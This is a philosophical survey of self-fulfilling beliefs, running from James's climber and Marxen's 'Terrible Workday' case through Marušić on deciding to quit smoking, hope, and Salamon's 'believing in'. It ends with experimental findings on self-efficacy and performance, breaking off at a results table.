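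The difficulty with Antill's objection is that the believer has to take some attitude to the question, and suspending judgement isn't neutral here. Tal and Silva consider a proposition that is true if and only if you believe it, when your evidence is evenly balanced. An evidentialist would tell you to suspend judgement. But once you suspend judgement, you can see that the proposition is false because you don't believe it, so you should disbelieve it, and that disbelief is stable. Someone who follows the evidence therefore ends up turning down the million dollars and correctly believing that he won't get it. James said that waiting for evidence may be indistinguishable in practice from mistrust, and in cases like this one good reasoning leads from the first to the second.

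An evidentialist can accept this, saying that the reasoning reached the truth at each step and that being rational was never guaranteed to bring good results. But it does show that the evidentialist's procedure helps determine the outcome, and that in these cases it always favours the pessimist.

Antill thinks that we ought to believe a self-fulfilling proposition if its truth would be best. He distinguishes pragmatic reasons, which concern the advantages of holding a belief, from optimistic reasons, which concern how good it would be if the belief were true. A bribe to believe that the moon is hollow would be a pragmatic reason, and he agrees that it couldn't justify the belief. But when the facts depend on what you believe, he argues, you can settle what is true by deciding what will be true, much as you do when you form an intention. A reason to think an outcome would be good is then also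 a reason to think it will happen. Antill's theory would permit the climber's confidence but not the doubter's despair. But it depends on the believer having enough control to decide the outcome, and a man facing a gap of uncertain width has only partial control.

### Beliefs that would only probably be true

The second premise, that the belief would be true if held, is rarely certain outside these imaginary cases. Antill reserves the term "self-fulfilling" for a belief that is sufficient to make itself true, and he points out that this depends on who holds it and when. A tennis player's belief that she will win may be enough for her to beat a slightly better opponent, but not a much better one. It may help her if she holds it during the match, but not if she holds it only the evening before.

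James's examples fit only a weaker premise, that the belief would probably be true if held. The argument can still work with this premise, because people rationally hold many beliefs that might turn out false. Marxen's toothbrush proposition is an example, since he requires only that it be probable if believed. But the believer now needs to know roughly how much the belief contributes to its own truth, and James's climber doesn't know this.

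A belief may not be rational even if holding it guarantees that it is true. *Cogito, ergo sum*, Descartes's proof of his own existence, seems to support the rule that you may believe anything you would necessarily be right about. *Against the Doctrine of Infallibility* (2021) rejects this rule. It argues that you should not believe some propositions about your own beliefs, even though you could not be wrong in believing them, because believing one would immediately make the rest of your beliefs worse as a whole.

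### Friedrich's lunch

Marxen attacks the conclusion itself by asking what a person who accepts it should do. He holds that epistemic rationality is actionable, meaning that if it is rational for you to believe a proposition, it is rational for you to act as if it were probably true. Suppose good testimony makes it rational to believe that the queue is much shorter at one driving-licence office than at another. If it would make sense to drive to the first office given that its queue is probably shorter, then it makes sense to drive there.

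The word "probably" in Marxen's principle is important. Marxen adapts a case from Jessica Brown in which Liz rationally believes, on her parents' word, that she was born in England. Somebody offers her a bet in which she wins a dollar if she was and loses her home if she wasn't. If we took it as given that she was born in England, she could not lose the bet. But she should refuse it, because she might be wrong. Marxen's principle gives the right result, since the bet is bad even when it is very probable that she was born there.

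His next case, "Terrible Workday", concerns Friedrich, who keeps meticulous records of his workdays and knows that few are terrible. The sole cause of a terrible day is almost always his firm belief that it will be terrible, which depresses him and spoils the day. After a terrible day he always needs to see his therapist, and his only free time is the next day's lunch break. Tomorrow he is due to have lunch with his inflexible in-laws. If he cancels, he will have to appease them, perhaps with a gift certificate for a fancy restaurant, and he is short of money.

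Marxen puts the overall chance of a terrible day at 0.05. If Friedrich comes to accept that today will be terrible, the chance that it will be is 0.99, and if he comes to reject this, the chance that it won't be is 0.96. By the argument from "true if believed", it is rational for him to believe that today will be terrible, because that belief would almost certainly be true. By Marxen's principle, he should then call his therapist, cancel the lunch and buy the gift certificate.

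He should do none of this. There is a 95% chance that the day won't be terrible, so he would most likely offend his in-laws and spend money he can't spare to keep an appointment he doesn't need. Marxen concludes that it is not rational for Friedrich to believe that the day will be terrible, even though the belief would almost certainly be true if he held it.

Marxen thinks it is not rational to believe any proposition that is improbable now but would be probable if believed. Suppose you could bet on such a proposition at even odds without coming to believe it. The bet would be good if the proposition were probably true, but if its probability is 0.05, you would lose 90 cents on average for every dollar you staked. Since it isn't rational to take the bet, the proposition is not a fit basis for action, and so it is not rational to believe it.

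A defender of the argument might reject Marxen's principle. Derek Parfit held that what it is rational to do depends on your actual beliefs, whether or not they are rational. On that view Friedrich, who does not expect a terrible day, shouldn't cancel, and nothing follows about whether the belief would be rational. Marxen replies with the case of John Hinckley, who shot Ronald Reagan in 1981 because he was convinced it would make the actress Jodie Foster love him. The shooting made sense given Hinckley's beliefs, but it would be strange to call it rational. This is a good reply to Parfit's view. Still, someone could agree that only rational beliefs justify actions but deny that Marxen's principle applies when a belief changes the odds.

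If Marxen is right, the argument from the Canberra case also fails. It calls the belief in rain justified only because God will make it true, and Friedrich's case suggests that this is not enough. Marxen's bet applies most directly to improbable propositions, and nobody has said how probable rain in Canberra is. But if you are as likely to believe in rain as in a dry day, the chance of rain is 0.5, which would not justify cancelling a picnic as if rain were probable. This would remove one argument against the uniqueness thesis, but it would not prove the thesis.

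### Adding a disjunct

Marxen, in *Closing the Case on Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, gives a second argument, which does not depend on what people should do. He argues that two principles many philosophers accept clash with each other. The first is a closure principle: if it is rational to believe something, it is also rational to believe that it or something else is true. For example, if it is rational to believe that the shop is open, it is rational to believe that the shop is open or the moon is hollow. Adding a disjunct (the part after "or") can never make a proposition less likely. The second principle is that whatever is likely if believed is rational to believe. Marxen argues that we must give up the second.

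Friedrich's situation shows how a clash might arise. Under the second principle, it is rational for him to believe that today will be terrible. Under the first, it is then also rational for him to believe that today will be terrible or his office will burn down. But this vaguer belief need not depress him as the simpler one would. Suppose he could hold it without believing either half. Then its probability, now a little over 0.05, would stay low if he believed it. Neither side has a reason to call that belief rational, yet the two principles together imply that it is.

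Silva (2023), in *Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, defends self-fulfilling beliefs against this kind of argument, maintaining that at least some are rational to form and hold without strong evidence, and that this is compatible with a compelling closure principle. One possible way to reconcile the two is to consider the order in which Friedrich forms his beliefs. If he first comes to believe that today will be terrible, and knows that he believes it, then the chance of a terrible day is 0.99, and the "or" proposition is at least as likely, so he can infer it. The conflict arises only if the first principle lets him believe the "or" proposition while he still doesn't believe that the day will be terrible. A defender could therefore restrict closure to conclusions that people draw from beliefs they already hold. This would weaken the principle, because closure is normally meant to cover what it would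 be rational to believe as well as what someone already believes.

### How accuracy theories divide

Marxen's objection also affects accuracy-first epistemology. On some versions of it, an attitude is rational if adopting a different one would not give you higher expected accuracy. For Friedrich, this means comparing 0.99 with 0.96. He would be slightly more accurate as a pessimist, so on this view he should be one. Marxen says that Hilary Greaves, James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew reach this verdict in similar cases, and he thinks Friedrich's lunch counts against their views. He sees no such problem for the versions favoured by Jennifer Carr and by Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein.

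The difference is whether the calculation includes a credence's effect on the world. For example, Friedrich might have a credence of 0.99 that the day will be terrible if he accepts that claim, and 0.04 if he rejects it. If we include the effect, each credence matches the chance it produces. The expected Brier score is then 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, for the pessimist and 0.04 × 0.96, or about 0.04, for the optimist. Lower scores are better, so the pessimist does better.

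If we leave out a belief's effect on its own truth, we score every credence against the present probability of 0.05. A credence of 0.99 then has an expected score of about 0.93, which is very poor, and the best credence is 0.05, with a score of about 0.05. This second method suits the idea that a belief should fit the world, whereas an action should change the world to fit our wishes. A person who adopts a pessimistic belief because it will make the world worse, and therefore easier to predict, seems to be treating a belief as an action.

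The first method has some appeal because it directly applies the idea that accuracy is what matters. If a more accurate state of mind is available and you know how to get into it, it seems odd to refuse. But the method rewards making the world predictable as well as understanding it. Under this method, the climber with f(x) = 0.3 + 0.5x should be certain of landing, whereas under the second he should settle on his self-supporting credence of 0.6. The second method therefore better describes what it is to follow the evidence. But it doesn't rank self-supporting credences, so it cannot help the threshold climber choose between 0.1 and 0.9.

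### Adopting a belief and holding it

Marxen's objection seems to damage James's case, but it has less force against a man who is already confident than against one who is not. This is because, if Friedrich must either accept or reject that the day will be terrible, an overall chance of 0.05 that it will be terrible implies that he has only about a 1% chance of accepting it. The day is unlikely to be terrible largely because Friedrich is unlikely to believe that it will be.

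Suppose that he unexpectedly wakes up convinced that today will be terrible, and is aware of his conviction. His state of mind is new evidence, and given that evidence the chance of a terrible day is 0.99, so he should cancel the lunch. Once he has the belief, it is a fit basis for action, and it no longer violates Marxen's principle because the proposition is, in Marxen's own terms, no longer improbable.

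The confident climber is in the same position. If he knows that his credence of 0.9 gives him a 90% chance of landing, he can sensibly act on it, for example by leaving his spare food on the ledge to lighten his pack. A doubter with a 10% chance shouldn't leave his food behind, because he may decide to stay and wait for rescue. Each man is right to act on his own level of confidence, because it is part of his evidence. Marxen's argument doesn't show that the confident climber is irrational.

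The argument does apply to the doubter's change of mind. While his chance of landing is 0.1, he cannot cite the fact that he would probably land if he were confident as evidence that he will land. The handout on Reisner describes the same shift in Alice's case. Before she believes that 2 will appear, the only consideration in favour of the belief is that it would be true if she had it. Afterwards her reason is that she does believe it, which ensures that 2 will appear, and there is no longer a case for believing in −2. Many philosophers hold that a consideration is a reason for a belief only if someone could hold the belief for that reason. The consideration that led Alice to believe in 2 is replaced by ordinary evidence as soon as she believes it, so it may never have been a reason of the required kind.

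Tal and Silva offer a more permissive account. They suggest that evidence about what we can come to know could guide which beliefs we form, while evidence about what is probable guides which beliefs we keep. On this view, the climber who knows that confidence will get him across can rationally become confident. Tal and Silva don't claim to have settled the matter, and they acknowledge serious problems. One version of their principle implies that no false belief is rational. Another seems to allow a one-year-old to believe anything rationally, because a child who lacks the concept of being in a position to know something can't rationally believe that she is not in that position.

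They also distinguish between people who know what they will come to believe and people who do not, and this matters for the climber. Suppose that his threshold is still 0.5 and he can't tell whether he will find his nerve. If he thinks there's an even chance that he will, his overall chance of landing is half of 0.9 plus half of 0.1, which is 0.5, far above Friedrich's 0.05. If he knows from other frightening situations that he finds his nerve nine times out of ten, the overall chance is 0.82. He then has ordinary evidence that he will probably land before he feels confident, and a credence of 0.82 is enough to steady his legs. An evidentialist could not object to his confidence. The hard case for James is the climber who knows that he usually loses his nerve.

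James's example of the friend needs different treatment, because there the action helps make the belief true. If I greet a stranger warmly, as I would if he probably liked me, I help to make him like me, whereas cancelling lunch does nothing to make Friedrich's day terrible. So it may be rational to greet the stranger warmly even while I think he probably won't like me. It wouldn't be rational to act in other ways that make sense only if he already likes me, such as counting on him for a loan. So under Marxen's principle I still shouldn't believe yet that he likes me, but this does little harm to the friendship, since I can be warm without the belief. The climber, however, needs the state of mind itself, or something else that steadies his legs equally well.

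A climber who knows that he usually loses his nerve can still change his state of mind in ways that an evidentialist would accept. He can try an easier gap first, or ask a companion who has watched him jump whether he has ever cleared this distance. A success or an encouraging answer would give him evidence that he can land, and would also make him more confident. If the evidence takes his confidence past 0.5, his own confidence will be enough from there. Without such evidence, he can still have an excellent practical reason to become confident by any means he has, but he may be like a man with insomnia, who cannot fall asleep just because he has an excellent reason to.

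## Belief, intention, hope and "believing in"

James assumed that belief steadies the climber's legs. But a climber can resolve to jump, or hope to land safely, without being confident that he will make it. If resolve or hope would steady him just as well as confidence, he can have the benefit without believing anything beyond his evidence, and Clifford's objection would not apply.

The leap is a poor case for testing this, because nobody knows the climber's odds. Philosophers more often discuss giving up smoking. In *Belief and Difficult Action*, Berislav Marušić (2012) imagines a smoker who decides to quit. She throws away her cigarettes, tells her family that she won't smoke any more and moves a restaurant booking to the non-smoking section. She has read in a medical journal that most ex-smokers try several times, often eight to ten, before they stop for good. She has average willpower,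 no record of earlier attempts and no special incentive, such as the one Charles de Gaulle reportedly gave himself by announcing on television that he was quitting.

The statistic covers only people who eventually stopped, but it suggests that any single attempt usually fails. Suppose the smoker's chance of making this attempt last is 0.25, however firmly she has decided. Her doctor knows everything she knows and puts the chance at 0.25.

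### Predicting and deciding

If the smoker predicts whether she will quit, forming her credence from the evidence, she will agree with her doctor. Marušić thinks that she then hasn't seriously decided to quit, because a decision should settle what she will do, and someone who says "I've decided to quit, but I'll probably fail" has left that open. He concludes that a decision is serious only if the person believes she will carry it out. The smoker must therefore either believe against the evidence or give up on deciding seriously.

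She might decide only to try. But if trying means refusing a cigarette even when she badly wants one, it is as hard as quitting, and if it allows her to smoke whenever she feels like it, she has decided almost nothing. Marušić also doesn't think a moderate credence is enough. A person who gives his marriage a 0.66 chance of lasting cannot sincerely promise to stay for life, just as he couldn't sincerely say that a train will be on time if he gave that the same chance.

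Deciding may not require a belief about oneself at all. In an example from *Prediction and Decision* (2026), neuroscientists put a chip in your brain that controls your thoughts, and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will go for a walk, but you haven't decided to. The paper tentatively suggests that deciding means committing yourself to bringing about a change in the world, whereas predicting means affirming a proposition about yourself. If so, the smoker can decide to quit without thereby believing that she will, and Marušić needs a further argument that a serious person would both decide to quit and believe that she will.

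Marušić argues that someone who is serious about a goal, such as quitting smoking, plans, speaks and acts as if she will succeed, and that these are the usual signs of belief. On his view, if she expects to be smoking next week, it is irrational for her to move her restaurant booking to a non-smoking table. But she may move it because sitting away from smokers will help her to quit. She loses nothing by doing so, and it makes sense at a credence of 0.25 that she will succeed. Marušić answers that somebody who expects to fail ought to hedge, but she can do that too, by keeping a clinic's number in case she starts again.

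### Velleman on intention

David Velleman, who defends self-fulfilling beliefs, thinks an intention is one. Marušić illustrates the idea with coffee. When you decide to have an espresso, you accept that you will have one, and because you accept it, you do. In Velleman's terms, you accept something in an ordinary belief so as to reflect the truth, and in an intention so as to create it. You form the intention by considering what you want, and the evidence comes afterwards, as with his other self-fulfilling beliefs. Velleman calls this "licensed wishful thinking".

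But Velleman says that a person is entitled to intend something only if he has reason to believe that he will do it if he intends to. So fully accepting the proposition must make it likely, with f(1) close to 1. The espresso case easily meets this condition, although the machine might break down. The smoker's case doesn't, because her chance is 0.25 even when she is fully resolved. Under Velleman's principle, then, she doesn't seem entitled to form the intention at all, although Marušić notes that Velleman also explains how someone could intend to learn Chinese, which most people who start don't manage.

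Marušić objects that a rule like this would forbid many of our most important decisions, such as saving for a house or promising to look after our parents in old age. The rule also offers little help to someone who has already decided. You shouldn't walk into a minefield, he says, but once you are in one, it may be best to stay put.

### Marušić on what is up to us

Marušić himself thinks the smoker may believe she will quit because quitting is up to her. By his definition, something is up to you if the only way you could fail is by ceasing to try. Quitting smoking meets this definition because you fail only if you light a cigarette, whereas you could do your best to get into Yale Law School and still lose to stronger applicants. Baumeister (2017), in a review of research on addicted smokers, gives this some support. He reports that smokers seem generally able to abstain and quit, and suggests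 that addictive smoking may resemble a habit that continues unless the smoker makes an effort to counter it.

Marušić thinks that when something is up to us, we should settle whether it will happen by asking what to do. A smoker with good reasons to quit should decide to quit and believe that she will, even if the evidence shows that she is likely to fail. Her doctor, who has the same evidence, should still doubt it. In his view, the standards of evidence don't apply to her belief, because she isn't trying to describe a fact independent of her. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, add that evidence of likely failure still prevents her from knowing that she will quit, so she should believe it without claiming to know it.

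This also offers an answer to Bernard Williams's argument that nobody can knowingly believe at will. Marušić borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman, in which a university department head offers a raise to everyone who, thirty seconds from now, believes that their office lights are on. Feldman says he would run to the switch. Marušić changes the offer to cover everyone who believes that their lights will be on in thirty minutes. Then Feldman need only decide to turn them on when he gets back to his office. Marušić argues that we can control our beliefs about what we will do to the extent that we control what we do.

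Marušić approvingly quotes James's claim that faith based on desire is lawful where the truth depends on our own action, but he goes further than James needs to. The climber with a threshold can hold a credence of 0.9 that matches the chance it creates, whereas the smoker's belief doesn't support itself, because she will probably fail even if she holds it.

In another way, Marušić's permission falls short of what James wants. The climber can push off with all his strength and still miss the far side, so landing isn't up to him. Marušić lets us set aside some ways of failing, such as the possibility of being abandoned, which everybody at a wedding understands is beside the point. But the climber can hardly set aside the width of the gap. Marušić's view therefore permits him to believe that he will jump without flinching, but not that he will land.

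The two philosophers also give different reasons for belief. James's climber should be confident because confidence will help him. Marušić's smoker should believe that she will quit because quitting is worthwhile, whether or not the belief helps. Ziska (2015), in *Belief, Rationality, and Truth*, defends a similar position, which he describes as neither evidentialist nor pragmatist. On this approach, the belief may not help to make itself true. In Feldman's office, the decision gets the lights turned on, and the belief that they will be on just accompanies it. Marušić allows that such beliefs and the intentions that go with them may be separate states of mind. So even if he is right that serious people believe they will succeed, their success may be due to their resolve rather than their belief.

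### The smoker's track record

The obvious objection to Marušić is that he asks the smoker to ignore what usually happens to people like her. Suppose somebody secretly offers her a bet at even odds that she will still be off cigarettes in a year, with a stake too small to affect her behaviour. If she believes she will succeed, she should accept. But if her chance of success is 0.25, she would lose an average of 50 cents for every dollar staked.

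Marušić replies that she shouldn't disregard her evidence, because it still bears on what to do and how to do it. The statistics show that quitting will be hard, which gives her a reason to make it easier. But that reason is sometimes too weak to justify steps she should take. Suppose a residential course costs $2,000 and would raise her chance of quitting from 0.25 to 0.5. If quitting is worth $20,000 to her, the course is worth $5,000, and she should pay for it. But if she takes it as settled that she will quit, the course can only make quitting more comfortable, and she might sensibly decide that the comfort isn't worth $2,000.

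Catherine Rioux makes this objection in *Hope* with the example of a man giving up coffee. He is late for work and has to decide whether to take a long detour to avoid a café. If he already believes that he will resist, the detour looks like a waste of time, even when anyone who knew him would tell him to take it. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues more generally that people may use predictions about their own choices in deliberation, without denying that the choices are theirs. A smoker who foresees that she will smoke if she goes to a certain bar can stay away, and she is still fully responsible if she goes.

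Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul, in *Grit*, take a position between ignoring the track record and letting it dictate one's expectations. They argue that grit, the capacity to persevere with difficult long-term goals, is more than willpower, because people often quit when they lose confidence that further effort will succeed. An earlier draft, Paul and Morton's *Grit* (2016), gives the examples of an author whose paper yet another journal has rejected and a candidate who fails a physical test. Each takes the setback as strong evidence that he lacks the ability. People with grit have what Morton and Paul call epistemic resilience, meaning they need stronger evidence than an impartial observer would before lowering their expectations.

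Suppose the smoker has a cigarette on the ninth day. Her doctor might lower the estimate of her chance of success from 0.25 to 0.1. With grit, she might keep her own estimate at 0.25 until she has lapsed several times. Morton and Paul defend this by appealing to a moderate permissivism. If the evidence allows more than one reasonable response, she may adopt the one that helps her carry on. They think this is rational only "to some extent", and that its rationality depends partly on whether she faces severe poverty or oppression.

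*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that this account neglects the significance of freedom and leaves unclear how a person's reasoning before she commits herself fits with her reasoning afterwards. Before she decides, for example, the smoker should weigh the odds as strictly as her doctor does, but afterwards she may weigh the same kind of evidence more leniently. She needs some reason to think that deciding entitles her to a different standard. Marušić's reason is that the outcome is up to her, but this is hard to combine with an account that is mostly about evidence.

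"Grit" permits less confidence than Marušić does. The smoker may be slow to give up an estimate that was reasonable at the start, but she may not begin by believing that she will quit when the statistics suggest that she probably won't. The paper offers even less support to James's climber, who jumps only once, with no earlier setbacks to interpret, and so has no reasonable confidence to protect.

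### Hope at long odds

Hope requires less evidence than belief does. According to Rioux, the standard definition of hope, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes, is wanting something and thinking it possible. She reports that Luc Bovens, Adrienne Martin and other philosophers find this inadequate, because two people can want something equally and think it equally likely, yet only one may be motivated to pursue it. Bovens suggests that the hopeful person also pictures the outcome. Rioux thinks hope involves attending to the outcome as something good and possible, without letting its low probability crowd out that thought.

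Her main example is Betsy, who has repeatedly failed to become athletic and decides to run a marathon. Betsy thinks her chances are low. Because she focuses on the possibility of finishing, she looks for methods she hasn't tried, such as running with a partner, cross-training and hiring an expensive coach. Betsy says she has decided to run and isn't confident she will manage it, but she doesn't believe she will fail either.

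On Marušić's view, Betsy hasn't seriously decided. Rioux finds this implausible because the decision constrains her other plans. For example, she would be irrational if she didn't register for the race, or if she entered a bicycle race on the same day. Neither would be irrational if she had only decided to take some steps towards a marathon and see what happened. She can also prepare for failure by putting aside some money for next year's race, provided she doesn't save so much that she can't afford the coach. Someone who took success for granted would see no point in doing that.

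Rioux holds that hope is irrational if you know that you will fail or that you will succeed, but Betsy knows neither. The smoker at 0.25 can therefore hope to quit without disagreeing with her doctor about anything. She can pay for the residential course because she thinks she would probably fail without it and hopes to succeed with it.

The hardest case for Rioux is a father who has tried several times to quit smoking and nearly burns down the house, with his children inside, by falling asleep with a cigarette in his mouth. He resolves to quit for good. His partner might feel that "I hope to" isn't good enough. Rioux answers that the father has a moral reason to promise but a stronger moral reason not to, since a promise would invite his family to rely on something he cannot rationally expect to do. Instead, he should tell them that he has decided to quit, that it will be very hard and that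 he understands what his smoking does to them. If hope leads him to better methods, he may one day have the evidence to make the promise. This seems the more honest course. But a frightened family might be more willing to support a man who says "I will", and if he needs their support to quit, being honest could make him less likely to succeed.

Rioux's argument is about finding means to an end, and she distinguishes hope from the willpower that resists a temptation when it arrives. The climber already has his means, which is to jump, and now needs steady legs. Thinking about the far side instead of the drop may well steady them, but her argument doesn't show that it would. She also concedes that attending to a good outcome doesn't always lead people to plan for it, and only experiments that separate expectation from fantasy can show how often it does.

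### Bets and pledges

Anna Salamon proposes another candidate in her online essay *Believing In* (2024). At an early test session of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, she asked volunteers to write down something they believed. She expected predictions, but they wrote things like "the environment" and "kindness". She thought then that they were confused, but she now thinks that "believing in" something is a distinct and useful attitude. On her account, a belief is like a bet on an outcome that the belief doesn't affect, while believing in something is more like backing a project on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to things that don't exist yet. The backer predicts that the project will be worth further investment and commits resources to it.

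Different standards apply to belief and to believing in something. How good an outcome would be has no bearing on how likely it is, if the belief doesn't affect it, but is an excellent reason to invest in it. A belief has a probability, whereas the strength of believing in something is how much a person is prepared to put into it. Salamon's example is Bob, who has invested deeply in a new bakery and is likely to persist through considerable hardship, but wouldn't be very surprised if it failed. Making a commitment public also often helps, because others can then join in. If enough people at a party show that they believe in turning it into a dance party, somebody puts on the music.

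She also describes writing a difficult email. She might aim to finish it in three hours while expecting it to take ten because of interruptions and second thoughts. The three-hour aim guides many small decisions, such as how long to spend looking for a word. Evidentialists should have no objection, since she doesn't believe the email will take three hours.

The smoker can believe in quitting in this sense and still give herself a 0.25 chance of succeeding. She does need to predict that the effort is worth making at those odds, and that prediction needs ordinary evidence. Clifford could have agreed, since he thought we often have a duty to act on probabilities.

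Marušić imagines planning a dinner to which you have invited your friend Caitlin, who probably can't come. You can set a place for her and cook enough food, but you can't sincerely tell your son that she will be there. A smoker who pledges "I won't smoke any more" may likewise mislead a listener who hears it as a forecast. Salamon's test is whether a statement would still have its intended effect if listeners could see the process that produced it. If the smoker's family know that she expects to find quitting very hard, and support her because she has committed herself, her pledge passes. If they give up their own precautions because they think she has a good chance of quitting, the pledge fails.

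Other writers on reasoning advise athletes, and anyone else who needs nerve, to separate the feeling of certainty from their estimate of how likely they are to succeed. The feeling is a state of excitement and concentration that usually accompanies a high credence, but a person may be able to have it without one. On this view, the climber could make himself feel certain while still thinking he has an even chance.

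It is unclear how many people can do this. Salamon says it took her about 20 hours of practice, playing difficult games and trying to win even though she knew she probably wouldn't. It was hard at first partly because missing a target hurt her pride. She asks readers to report their own experience, since hers may not be typical. A man on a ledge has less time to practice, and he is afraid of dying.

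### If hope would do as well

Suppose that hope also steadies the threshold climber, whose chance of landing jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 once his credence reaches 0.5. If he concentrates on the far side and commits to the jump, his chance rises from 0.1 to 0.6, even though he still doubts that he will land. If he knows this, his hope is evidence that he will land, and he can raise his credence to 0.6. That is past the threshold, so his chance rises to 0.9, and he can raise his credence to match. He ends up as confident as James wanted him to be without ever believing ahead of his evidence, so he would not need James's permission to do so.

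Hope has to be fairly powerful for this to work. If it raises his chance only to 0.3, his accurate credence is also 0.3, and he remains a doubter. A credence of 0.9 would still be accurate if he had it, but he couldn't reach it by following his evidence. James's permission still applies in cases like this, where confidence raises the climber's chance more than hope and resolve can, and he has no time to practise on an easier gap. How common such cases are is a question about human psychology.

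Hope is also a weak substitute for belief when someone is deciding whether to continue. A smoker can hope to quit at a credence of 0.25 or 0.01, but at 0.01 an expensive course is probably a bad use of her money, and a sensible person might stop trying. If she stops when she would have succeeded by continuing, her accurate estimate has led her to miss the chance to quit. Morton and Paul's account of grit reduces this risk somewhat, since it allows her estimate to fall more slowly than an observer's would.

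Hope would not be enough for James's train passengers either. A passenger who hopes the others will rise against the robbers, but thinks it unlikely, is reckless if he stands up. Here, what James called faith has to be a belief about what the other passengers will do.

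## What experiments show about confidence and success

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied an idea closely related to James's claim, called self-efficacy, which means a person's belief in his ability to do a particular task. The Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura, who originated the idea, proposed in *Self-efficacy* (1977) that this belief determines whether people take on something difficult, how much effort they make and how long they persist. In *Self-efficacy mechanism in human agency* (1982), he added that people with serious doubts slacken or give up when they run into trouble, citing studies including one by Weinberg, Gould and Jackson (1979).

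Bandura's theory is mostly about how confidence makes people try harder and for longer. But James's climber makes a single jump that lasts about a second, and James thought confidence would help by giving the climber better control of his feet.

### Athletes who expect to do well

Confident athletes tend to perform better. A 2000 meta-analysis by Moritz, Feltz, Fahrbach and Mack combined the results of 45 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between self-efficacy and performance in sport. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two things have no tendency to rise or fall together. Even if the whole correlation came from confidence improving performance, confidence would account for about 14% of the variation in performance.

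Lecture slides by the sports scientist Andreas Bund break the figure down. The correlation was 0.47 when performance was judged subjectively and 0.34 when it was measured objectively. It was 0.39 for familiar tasks and 0.31 for novel ones. The lower figure in each pair is the relevant one for the climber, because the leap has an objective outcome and the climber has never made one like it. Woodman and Hardy (2003), in *The relative impact of cognitive anxiety and self-confidence upon sport performance*, also found that the correlation varied. It was 0.29 for men and 0.04 for women, and 0.33 in high-standard competition and 0.16 at lower standards.

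*Pre-Event Self-Efficacy and Sports Performance* (2023) covers 44 articles and 55 separate samples. Measuring confidence before the event avoids the mistake of asking winners afterwards how sure they had been. But an athlete who won last month has good reason to be confident today, and whatever made her win then will probably help her again.

Bund quotes the conclusion of Moritz and colleagues that self-efficacy is "both a cause and effect of performance", but a correlation between the two cannot show how much each affects the other. Suppose that 100 strong climbers land 80% of their jumps and put their chances at 0.8, while 100 weak climbers land 40% and put theirs at 0.4. A survey of all 200 would show success rising exactly in step with confidence, even if confidence contributed nothing. Anyone who mistook that line for the chance function would wrongly conclude that the weak climbers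 could double their chances by doubling their confidence.

### The same person over time

Comparing a person with herself removes differences in talent, but not the effect of practice. Suppose a new darts player records her confidence before each weekly match. If her confidence and scores both rise over ten weeks, practice may have raised both. A more informative test is whether she scores above her own trend in the weeks when she is unusually confident.

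Sitzmann and Yeo (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Within-Person Self-Efficacy Domain*, pooled studies that followed people over time. After correction for measurement error, the correlation between a person's self-efficacy and performance was 0.23. When they allowed for a steady trend, it fell to 0.06, which was not distinguishable from zero. Past performance was more strongly linked to self-efficacy, with a correlation of about 0.4 before they allowed for the trend. Richard, Diefendorff and Martin (2006), in *Revisiting the Within-Person Self-Efficacy and Performance Relation*, also found that people who did well became more confident, but that their confidence did not then improve their performance. This was true both of students' exam results and of a computerised learning task.

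However, Sitzmann and Yeo's method may remove part of confidence's effect along with the trend. If the darts player keeps practising because she thinks she can become good, her confidence is one of the causes of her trend. Their result counts against the idea that people perform better on days when they feel more confident, but it is weaker evidence about whether confidence keeps people practising for years.

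Some psychologists think that confidence can do harm. W. T. Powers predicted this in 1991 from perceptual control theory, which holds that people act to close the gap between how things seem to them and how they want things to be. Someone who thinks the gap is nearly closed eases off. Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues tested this in *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance* (2002) with 87 undergraduates who played an analytic game. LearnLab's *Overconfidence in Self-Efficacy* identifies the game as Mastermind. Players work out a hidden code from the clues that follow each guess. For 43 of the students, the program declared an early guess correct whatever it was, so that they seemed to have solved the puzzle in three tries. Players in an earlier experiment had needed more than six on average.

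The 43 players with inflated confidence did worse on the next game. Because the researchers had created the extra confidence, past skill cannot explain the result. Vancouver attributes it to overconfident players making more mistakes. Yeo and Neal (2006), in *An examination of the dynamic relationship between self-efficacy and performance*, found a similar pattern without any deception. Participants practised an air traffic control task, and each tended to do worse when they felt more confident of doing it well.

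Bandura objected that Mastermind is a series of unconnected puzzles in which players learn nothing from one to the next. Vancouver replies on an Ohio University page that if self-efficacy helps only where people can learn step by step, Bandura has added a new restriction to his theory. Vancouver also acknowledges that it is an open question whether the harm extends to tasks where performances build on one another. The restriction would exclude the climber too, who gets only one jump and so cannot learn step by step.

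The two sides disagree less about preparation. According to Wood's *An Examination of the Relationships Among Preparatory Efficacy, Practice Effort, and Performance* (2011), Bandura himself predicted that some self-doubt before a competition may help because it makes people prepare harder. Both theories therefore allow for the complacent student.

### Raising expectations at random

The most direct test of James's claim is in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism* (Tenney, Logg and Moore, 2015), which opens by quoting his sentence about the wisdom of believing what one desires. Tenney, Logg and Moore first studied what people think about optimism. One group of participants read about Jane, who had a 65% chance of success in a new business, and said what she should believe her chance was. They wanted her to be accurate if she had decisions to make, such as how to plan her other finances, and optimistic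 if she needed motivation to work hard.

The researchers then tested whether optimism improves performance. Volunteers took a practice test, and a computer randomly told each of them to expect a score of either 70% or 30% on the real one. In one experiment, they had to guess the ages of people in photographs to within three years, and correct answers earned them entries in a $50 lottery. In the others, they solved maths problems. Other volunteers, paid for accuracy, learned how the experiment worked and predicted how each group would do. The table gives the average percentage of questions each group expected to answer correctly and the average percentage it did.

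| Test | Told 70%: expected, scored | Told 30%: expected, scored | Gain from optimism | Gain that observers predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages, online | 65.8, 42.7 | 43.9, 39.4 | 3.3 points | 14.2 points |
| Maths, online | 68.4, 45.3 | 46.5, 44.0 | 1.3 points | 12.4 points |
| Maths, in person at Berkeley | 70.4, 54.4 | 56.9, 54.0 | 0.4 points | 28.9 points |
| Maths, online, with a third group given no forecast | 64.1, 38.4 | 48.4, 45.0 | −6.6 points | 14.6 points |

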